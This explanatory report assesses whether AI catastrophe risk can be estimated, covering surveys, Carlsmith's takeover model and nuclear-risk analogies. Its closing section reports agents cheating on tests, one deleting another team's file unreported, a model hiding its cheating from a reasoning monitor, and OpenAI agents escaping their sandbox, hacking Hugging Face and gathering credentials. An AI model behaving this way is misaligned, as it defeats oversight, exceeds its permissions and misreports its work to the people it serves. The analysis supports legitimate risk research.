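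| | panel experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 2100 | median 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| | panel experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 2100 | median 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| **Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable damage to society** | Delphi experts, 2025, on dangerous capabilities only | 2030 | mean 21.5%, or 12% with safeguards | Saeri and colleagues |
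| **At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage because of AI** | panel experts, 2026 | 2050 | median 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| | panel superforecasters, 2026 | 2050 | median 70% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| | panel members of the public, 2026 | 2050 | median 35% | Forecasting Research Institute |

### What a legislator can do with the numbers

The surveys undermine the version of the religion claim that says fear of AI is confined to effective altruists and readers of LessWrong. Thousands of researchers from six publication venues gave a median risk of 5%, and those who had hardly thought about the matter did not give much less. In the AI Impacts defence of the survey, Grace adds that people used to assume nobody who worked on AI was worried, which would have been a good reason for everyone else to relax, but that this assumption turned out to be false.

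The critics have a stronger case when they say that no number for the risk is justified, because none of these groups has a record of forecasting catastrophes. Agreement among them would not help much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports the answers of 241 AI models to the question surveyed researchers had answered. The models' mean answer was 10.2%, and their answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' had. But such models learn from much of the same text, so their answers are closer to one answer repeated than to 241 independent ones. Human forecasters who read the same blogs have this problem too, to a lesser degree.

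Comparisons between estimates are more useful than the estimates themselves. An expert whose figures are all ten times too high can still be right that rapid progress is more dangerous than slow progress, or that safeguards would cut the risk by nearly half. These judgements can also be wrong, but they don't depend on knowing whether the risk is 0.4% or 4%, and they are closer to what a legislator has to decide.

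In the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and then 100 more researchers, among efforts to prevent different existential risks. Hadshar reports that both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share each time. The superforecasters did so even though they put the chance of extinction by AI this century below 0.5 per cent.

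## Whether a risk model can produce a defensible probability

The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% were personal judgements. An engineer, by contrast, estimates how likely a bridge is to collapse by calculating the loads and the strength of the steel, and anyone who doubts her answer can look for a mistake in the calculation. If somebody could do this for AI, the claim that no defensible probability can be given would be false, however much the forecasters disagreed.

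### Why Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class of past events ever matches a new case exactly. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Two insurers using different sets of past drivers might get estimates 20% apart, which is close enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to forecast, though the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock argues that even an unprecedented Greek exit from the euro would resemble other failed negotiations and abandoned treaties. For AI extinction, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these helps anyone judge whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which is most of what a forecaster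 needs to know.

A good enough model can make up for a lack of past cases. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a burglar at two-thirds because he knows the man is searching a particular set of plaster busts for a jewel. Researchers have tried something similar for AI by guessing how much computation a human brain does and predicting when computers will match it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those guesses flimsy, and even a perfect one would not show whether people could keep control of AI.

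The remaining basis for a probability is forecasters' judgement. Participants in the 2022 tournament explained their forecasts at length. Some imagined an AI that accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster, while others thought an AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such speculation makes a forecaster's hunch better than anybody else's.

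A forecaster's good record is a reason to trust a hunch only if the record comes from similar questions. If someone with a superb record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because elections are too different from alien landings.

### Two forecasters who are hard to tell apart

Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection to track records applies even if the questions are similar enough. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who always know the true probability of an event. F reports it accurately, but G never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is plainly better, and the difference is the kind that matters for extinction. How many forecasts would F need to have a 95% chance of outscoring G?

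Under the *logarithmic score*, a forecaster earns the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. Let ε stand for G's floor, here 0.01, and let the true probabilities be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The calculation then goes roughly as follows:

1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which are a fraction ε of the total.
2. On those events, F's expected score is better by an amount of order ε.
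3. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is therefore of order ε × ε = ε², or about 0.0001.
4. Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores is uncertain by about √(0.1/*N*).
5. That uncertainty must be smaller than ε² for the advantage to show, so *N* must be of order 1/ε⁴. With ε = 0.01, that is a hundred million forecasts.

The Brier score, the squared-gap rule that tournaments often use, penalizes G's error even less. The number of forecasts needed is then on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

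Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody can detect a forecaster who consistently overestimates rare events. The required number of forecasts is so large partly because F and G forecast different events, and partly because 99 in every 100 of those events are irrelevant to the difference between them. Suppose both forecast the same thousand events, all with true chances below 1%. G's figures would imply that about ten would happen, but only about five would, and F would score better roughly 19 times in 20. A thousand well-chosen questions is a lot, but a patient organisation could manage it. However, the questions would have to be about ordinary rare events, such as whether a particular bank fails this month, so we still would not know whether skill at forecasting them carries over to AI.

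Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published figures are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and because a high p(doom) can signal membership among people who work on AI safety. They add that under the logarithmic score, a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose the top of their range. As with the squared-gap rule, this incentive disappears when the question is about extinction. The suspicion about who becomes a forecaster or an AI researcher is more plausible, but it provides no estimate of how much to subtract from the published figures.

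### In defence of numbers

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman of the forecasting website Metaculus defends the forecasters, arguing that everyone makes claims about the future and that people who avoid numbers use vaguer words instead. When 23 NATO officers put percentages on phrases such as "almost certainly" and "probably", their answers varied widely. A minister who hears that a risk is "negligible" doesn't know whether the adviser means one in fifty or one in a million.

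Hickman also values numbers because they show what would change someone's mind. In her example, one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. If an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, the first would raise their estimate to one in a thousand and the second only to 10.2%. The difference arises because the first had given such an attack a 1% chance, while the second had expected it.

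The first person's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, gives an overall chance of at least one in 100,000, ten times the one in a million that this person started with. Hickman calls the change a tenfold update, so she probably meant one in 100,000 where she wrote one in a thousand, which would make the figures consistent. The error supports her case in a way, because readers can catch a contradiction between numbers much more easily than one between "very unlikely" and "somewhat more worrying".

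Her evidence that such forecasts can be accurate comes from the war in Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% by 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. The forecast is impressive, but there have been many invasions, and troops on a border are a familiar warning. It is good evidence for assigning probabilities to wars, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept.

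A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they can know that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk if nobody can estimate that risk. They answer that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. This is an argument about political legitimacy. It could justify leaving AI alone, but it can't show that restrictions would increase the risk. To be consistent, someone who says the risk can't be estimated has to reject the claim that it is tiny as well as the claim that it is 10%.

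But the objection doesn't show that the risk is substantial. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes a man called Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. Geologists' figures imply about one in 14,000, so his estimate is about 700 times too high. People who say "I don't know, so perhaps 5%" about AI may be making the same mistake, but nobody has comparable figures to correct them.

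### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to break the risk into parts. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides one kind of catastrophe, a takeover by misaligned AI before 2070, into six steps, and gives each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same steps to superforecasters, and Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

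| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, and afford, AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion | 65% | 80% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Building such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
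| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. They end up permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six multiplied** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |
| **Overall estimate given** | **about 5%** | **1%** |

Carlsmith's sum is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

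and anyone can check it. But every number that goes into it is a subjective probability. The 65% in the first step comes from his own view of AI progress, helped by other people's research, and he invites readers to put in theirs. His 40% in the third reflects two opposite hunches, that it is very hard to give a machine exactly the right goals, and that ordinary testing will reveal many of the problems before anyone uses the system. Someone who guesses every item in a household budget can add up the column correctly and still have no idea whether they can afford a holiday.

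When Carlsmith put in low and high guesses for each step, the total probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022, about a year after publishing the report, he raised the total to more than 10% in a short note that gave no new figures for the separate steps.

The breakdown is more useful for showing which steps most affect the total. In 2021 many people would have disputed the first two steps, and the agents of 2026 have made both look far more likely. Yet if we set both to 100% and leave the rest unchanged, the total only rises from 5% to about 10%. A reader who has watched AI improve quickly has therefore learned much less about the likelihood of Carlsmith's catastrophe than it may seem, unless that progress is also evidence about steps 3 to 5.

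The model also shows where people disagree, though it can't settle the disagreement. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own figures, and their estimates of the total risk ranged from 0.00002%, from Thorstad, to above 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. Thorstad and Kokotajlo gave similar probabilities for the first step, 75% and 77%. The fifth step was whether machines that had already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity, and there Thorstad's figure was 0.5% and Kokotajlo's was 95%.

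The superforecasters' figures have the same pattern. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three steps and far more optimistic on the last three. Their 40% on the sixth step isn't really a forecast, because it depends on whether a future run by machines would be bad, which Carlsmith calls mostly a question of ethics. Replacing it with his 95% would raise the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%. But when asked directly for the overall probability, they said 1%, about five times the 0.2% from their own steps. After reading their reasons, Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards theirs.

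### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

The gap between 0.2% and 1% is an example of an old worry about long chains of probabilities. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver wrote that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. As titotal explains, Silver probably went wrong by treating the stages as unrelated. A candidate who has survived four of them is probably stronger than anyone realised, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%.

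Splitting a prediction into many steps can make the total too low, an error Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and they are reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 97%, so each additional step lowers the total. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Soares objects to listing the steps to catastrophe and would rather list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Multiplying those probabilities makes survival look unlikely. Carlsmith concedes that his result is a lower limit even for his own kind of catastrophe, because AI could take over without every step being true. He also tried a version with three steps, which gave 65% × 35% × 20%, or just under 5%, but he deliberately kept his answers consistent across the two versions, so their agreement is not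 an independent check.

Outcomes that require many separate events are less likely, and a forecaster who ignored the stages of a nomination contest would have overrated every candidate who briefly led the polls. Neither supporters nor critics of splitting a forecast into stages can show that the other side's model structure is wrong. Bridge models have this problem to a lesser degree, because engineers can load a beam until it breaks.

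Another criticism is that Carlsmith's calculation hides how unsure people are about each step. In 2022 a health economist applied a method that Oxford researchers had used to estimate the chance that we are alone in the universe. The economist asked 42 readers of online forums for their probabilities for steps much like Carlsmith's, but without the 2070 deadline and assuming that someone builds AGI. A computer then took one answer to each question, possibly from different people, and multiplied them. It did this 5,000 times.

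Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or more. The results are lopsided because each is a product of probabilities, so one low answer makes it small however high the others are. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change that. The headline figure was 1.6%, whereas multiplying the typical answer to each question gave 18.7%.

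Most of this apparent tenfold cut in the risk comes from two choices. One was to summarise the 5,000 results with the geometric mean of the odds, a kind of average that gives a lot of weight to very low figures. The ordinary average was 9.6%, and it is the right one for deciding what to do. If a doctor thinks an operation is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 39% risk of death, the patient's chance of dying is 20%.

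The other choice was to mix different people's answers. If an optimist gives 10% at each of six steps and a pessimist gives 95%, their totals are one in a million and 74%, which average 37%. If we pick each answer at random from one or the other, the average drops to about 2%, because a run of six pessimistic answers becomes rare. But the two disagree about how the world works, and if the pessimist is right about one step, he is more likely to be right about the next. When the economist kept each respondent's answers together, the ordinary average came to about 17%, close to the original 18.7%.

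So the risk remains, but the point about the spread is a good one. The same group's beliefs are compatible with a very safe future and a very dangerous one, and a single figure of 5% or 15% hides both. The economist also found that the question that best separated these two futures was whether people could contain a system trying to take over.

### Asteroids, and the people who might deflect them

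Asteroids are the exception that Narayanan and Kapoor allow. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and because impacts become rarer with size in a regular pattern, they can estimate how often a very large one occurs. Data from nuclear tests, combined with physics, indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an annual probability of about one in a billion for a large impact. Astronomers have also found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre and can calculate the path of each.

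A risk model can have plenty of data about small events and still give an unreliable probability for a catastrophe. titotal takes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of attacks falls smoothly as the number of deaths rises. Extending the trend line to the whole human population gives a three in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously. The trend would have to hold for attacks ten million times larger than the largest in the data, and a slight downward bend in the line would cut the answer by a factor of a thousand or more. The slope also changed during the 50 years. An asteroid follows the same laws of motion whatever its size, but a group planning to kill everyone would have little in common with one planning to bomb a railway station. A similar graph of deaths caused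 by AI would have far fewer points, all from systems much weaker than the ones people fear.

Even for asteroids, astronomers can estimate only the natural part of the risk. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that people would manage to deflect a large one. This doesn't matter for most purposes, because a government deciding whether to pay for a deflection programme wants to know the risk without it, which astronomers can estimate.

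AI has no such starting point, as another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out, because without human action there would be no AI and no risk. A forecaster also can't assume that developers would do nothing about safety, since companies want products that follow instructions and would work on control anyway. Carlsmith's figures already include his guess about how people will react. He doubts the fourth step partly because he expects smaller accidents first and expects people to respond to them. If a government decided that his 5% was acceptable and did nothing, it would remove part of the reason the figure was so low.

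### How engineers estimated the risk of a meltdown

Nuclear engineers faced a problem more like the one with AI. In the early 1970s no commercial reactor had suffered a major meltdown, so they had no accidents to count, and the danger depended on machinery and people rather than orbits. They used *probabilistic risk assessment*, which estimates the chance of an accident by combining the chances of the failures that lead to it.

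The method starts from something that could set off an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails. To use invented numbers, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that route leads to a meltdown once in 100,000 years. Engineers calculate the chance that the cooling fails from the chances that its pumps, valves and switches fail. Then they add up the frequencies of all the routes to a meltdown they can find.

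The Reactor Safety Study (1975), which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed for the American government, applied this method to two reactor designs. It estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites. The comparison delighted the industry, but critics attacked both it and the estimate.

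In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's method and wanted regulators to use it more. But the group could not say whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and was certain that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The study had warned that small leaks of this general kind contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that had preoccupied regulators.

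The final number held up less well. By 2011, after roughly 14,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, five power reactors had suffered major meltdowns at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 3,000 reactor-years, though most of those reactor-years came from designs the study had not examined. Failures with shared causes are a recurring difficulty. If two emergency generators each fail one time in 100, both should fail one time in 10,000, unless the same event stops both. At Fukushima, one tsunami knocked out almost all of the emergency generators.

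Carlsmith's six steps look like one branch of a reactor study, but the engineers had records of how often pumps and valves fail, and they didn't face an opponent. Carlsmith observes that radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it, so if it could get past one safeguard, it would probably try the others too. Failures of separate safeguards would then be linked in a way that no record of accidental failures could reveal.

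Still, the Reactor Safety Study seems to have been useful even though its total was unreliable. Engineers who knew that small leaks mattered most could train operators to deal with them without knowing whether the right total was one in 20,000 or one in 3,000. It takes a much better model to estimate the total well enough to show that reactors are safer than meteorites than to identify which valve to fix.

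### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Physicists have produced some of the smallest probabilities ever given for the end of the world. Before the particle collider at Brookhaven, near New York, began work in 2000, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a speck of unusual matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been colliding throughout the universe for billions of years, often with more energy, without destroying the stars. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation.

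Ord and colleagues ask what such a figure means. It gives the probability of a disaster *if the argument is sound*, whereas the public wants to know the probability of a disaster. Writing *X* for the disaster and *A* for the argument being sound, the two are related by

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

The first term covers the case where the physicists are right, and the second the case where they have made a mistake. In their example, a report gives a risk of one in a billion. The chance that the report contains a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if it does is also one in a thousand. The second term is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. This is a thousand times larger than the report's figure, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

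A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is hardly pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would have to be retracted. Careful physicists have made large mistakes even when they knew that lives were at stake. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The Brookhaven analysis had about 30 steps, and an error rate of one in 10,000 at each would give it a 0.3% chance of being wrong somewhere. It did have a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been around to observe the alternative, which is also a problem with the record of failed doomsdays. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out and repaired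 the argument in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year, lower than the original.

The same reasoning applied to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, whose opponents went to court to stop it. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote the main analysis of the danger from black holes at the collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Winning the British national lottery five times in a row, with one ticket each time, is more likely. Nobody can be that sure of a chain of reasoning, so the figure means very little as an estimate of what will happen.

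Ord and colleagues calculated what people would have to believe for the collider to be acceptable. If a disaster would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive, and society would tolerate an expected loss of 1,000 lives, the second term must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They admit that nobody has much idea what that last probability is, but they describe how physicists can reduce the problem. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three separate arguments about black holes: they should evaporate at once, stable ones would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and any that were both stable and dangerous would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The Earth would be in danger only if all three arguments failed.

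For AI, the formula most undermines very low estimates. Thorstad's estimate is 0.00002%, or one in five million. If there is even a 1% chance that his reasoning is badly mistaken, and the risk in that case is 5%, the total rises to about 0.05%, which is 2,500 times higher. Even if his arguments are good, a figure that low requires more confidence than philosophical arguments about the future can usually justify. The chance of a mistake also lowers extremely high estimates.

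The formula is much less informative about a middling figure such as Carlsmith's 5%. If his argument has an even chance of being sound, the total risk is 2.5% plus half of whatever the risk would be if it isn't. That unknown risk could be close to zero, for a total of about 2.5%, or it could be 40%, for a total of 22.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that we can't use a model to find out which, because a model can't supply the probability of a disaster if the model itself is wrong. The formula can therefore show that some numbers, including very reassuring ones, are too extreme to believe, but it doesn't produce a number of its own.

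### Counting cyberattacks

Narrower harms are easier to model. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) borrow methods from the nuclear industry to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from nine types of cyberattack. For each type, they multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

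In an invented example, 50 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $2 million of damage per success, which costs their victims $100 million a year. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the success rate to 8%, the cost would be $320 million. Murray and colleagues break the chance of success down into the stages of an attack, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there. They used past attacks and intelligence about hackers to set the starting values for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and had an expert review each model.

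The effect of AI is the difficult part to estimate. Murray and colleagues link it to *benchmarks*, standard sets of hacking problems that developers use to test their systems. For one of the nine types of attack, nine security experts in a small Delphi study estimated how each quantity would change if criminals had an AI that could solve problems of a given difficulty. For the other eight, language models simulated experts to produce the estimates, and a human expert looked for implausible ones. A computer then drew thousands of values from the resulting ranges to produce a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

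In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of 2025 increased the expected damage. An AI that could solve every problem in the benchmarks would increase it considerably more. No single quantity accounted for the rise, and AI didn't consistently help either amateurs or skilled attackers more. The human experts gave fairly similar probabilities but differed much more on quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers. The simulated experts usually expected less additional damage than the humans did and were surer of their answers, which is worrying if they are to replace people in most of the models.

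Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions yet. They publish them so that other experts can find the estimates they disagree with, and they hope that regulators will eventually be able to set limits on expected harm. Such limits are more realistic for cyberattacks than for extinction. Attacks happen every day, and investigators and insurers record many of the losses, so in a few years someone can compare the predictions with what happened and correct the model. When a model of rare disasters also predicts smaller and more common ones, Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether those occur at the predicted rate.

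The nine models leave out most of what people mean by AI catastrophe. They cover only deliberate misuse by people, so they count human groups as attackers and exclude AI systems that start attacks for their own purposes. They measure harm as economic damage in an average year, which is reasonable for ransomware but not for the permanent loss of control over a government or an army. The benchmarks also have a maximum score, so once an AI can solve every problem in them, the models can't reflect any further improvement in its hacking ability.

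## What experiments and recorded incidents show

Murray and colleagues could draw on records of real cyberattacks, but there was much less evidence for expecting a takeover by misaligned AI. The argument for a takeover has four steps: AI systems surpass people, end up with unintended goals, seek power because it serves those goals, and escape correction. In 2026 testers measured parts of the first two steps, and what a group of AI agents at OpenAI did that July is relevant to all four.

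### Breaking into a hardened network

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts this with April, when a model first got through a simulation of a small, weakly defended company. The new network has stronger defences, and AISI did not plant a way in.

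Zero Energy imitates the systems of a firm doing sensitive commercial research. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login, and was told only to gain administrator control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

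In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that the attacks took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. During the attacks, the models also did original security research, something AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

The conditions favoured the attackers, as AISI explains. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. One of the stronger Windows defences was off because it clashed with the simulation software, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real staff and none of the old equipment that accumulates in most companies. The lack of old equipment may have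 made the test harder, since attackers often get in through it.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, and a sceptic can check what that implies about its success rate. If its true rate on this network were below 78%, twelve successes in a row would happen less than one time in 20. This estimate applies only to this network under these conditions, and nobody knows how far the success rate would fall if a security team were on duty.

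The result supports the first step of the takeover argument with respect to hacking. It is not evidence about unintended goals, because AISI told the models to break in. It matters more immediately for misuse. Under OpenAI's own rules, a model's hacking ability counts as "Critical" if, among other things, the model can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that level.

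### How often agents cheat

Most of the evidence on the second step comes from *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a good score without doing the task properly. The customer-service agent that promises a refund it can't issue is an example.

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, began publishing how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest rate. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done. This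 is far less serious than a plan to seize power, but nobody had asked the agent to do it.

The model that did best in AISI's hacking test therefore cheated least in Gray Swan's. This fits an earlier AISI finding that newer or more advanced models are no more likely to cheat. CyberScoop, which reports the finding, says the researchers suspect that training methods cause the cheating. If they are right, the second step is not inevitable, and developers can make progress against it. A low cheating rate would be better evidence if we knew that the models couldn't detect that they were being tested. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but a model could still detect a test.

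AISI's researchers also warned that the problem could get worse even if the rate of cheating stays the same. If a company gave agents 10,000 tasks a day, they would cheat on about 80 of them at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, and the damage they could do each time would depend on what they had access to.

Measured cheating rates also depend heavily on how carefully auditors look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites two earlier audits of hacking tests, one of which found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and the other in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis, who works for the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts individually. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. When the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic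 failure, the overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more than before.

Cheating also affects the evidence on capability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cheating in all of the institute's capability tests, and notes that a model that cheats can appear to have an ability it lacks. In Kouremetis's study, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Logs that show cheating therefore weaken the case for fearing AI because of its test scores, as well as the case for dismissing reports of cheating.

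### When punishment hides the problem

Penalising a model for cheating during training can make the cheating harder to see. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it, often with the help of another AI, to catch misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described training a model on programming tasks and penalising it whenever another AI found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning.

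The penalty stopped some of the cheating, but most of it continued, and the model learned to keep its intention out of the written reasoning. An engineer who relied on that reasoning would have thought the training was working very well. Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on models' written reasoning.

The experiment bears on the fourth step because an attempt to correct a model partly taught it to leave out mentions of cheating. The training punished the model for mentioning a cheat, so it mentioned fewer of them, which doesn't require any intention to deceive. But the researchers were looking for this effect and tested one model on one kind of task, so the result is better evidence that correction can go wrong than that it must.

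### The agents that left their test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's account of what followed. The main model was a research system that OpenAI never meant to release. The test had 898 tasks, and none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access.

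Instead, they found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, where they looked for answers. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They then turned to OpenAI's internal networks and gained full administrator control of a research cluster, though nobody had told them to do any of this.

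Most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating, but some had read about the test online and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. This is fairly clear evidence for the second step, because OpenAI wanted to know how well the models could solve hacking problems, while the agents were trying to get a passing score.

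The third step, about power, also has some support. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, unlike Pinker's view that machines without evolved drives would take only what they need. But the agents sought access to computers, and OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to stop people from switching them off.

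The agents also disagreed with one another. Some read the messages, concluded the activity was unethical and refused to take part. One agent stopped because it recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised, but resumed after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of influence, with 20,111 agents using six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". The cheating also carried over to new problems. So a few cheats that the other agents could read about might have been enough to cause the behaviour at OpenAI, even without a fault that every agent shared.

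As for the fourth step, people did regain control, but slowly. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp the significance of the messages, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. An alarm at OpenAI on 19 July, more than seven weeks after the first signs, finally led to an investigation that uncovered what the agents were doing.

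OpenAI blames itself for much of this. The agents ran without many of the protections in its customers' versions, and in later tests those protections could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company also says that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But this monitoring depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing, and the experiment by Baker and colleagues shows they may not.

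Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face, but not the missed signs in May or most of the later activity on OpenAI's own networks. The public has to rely on the company for information about both.

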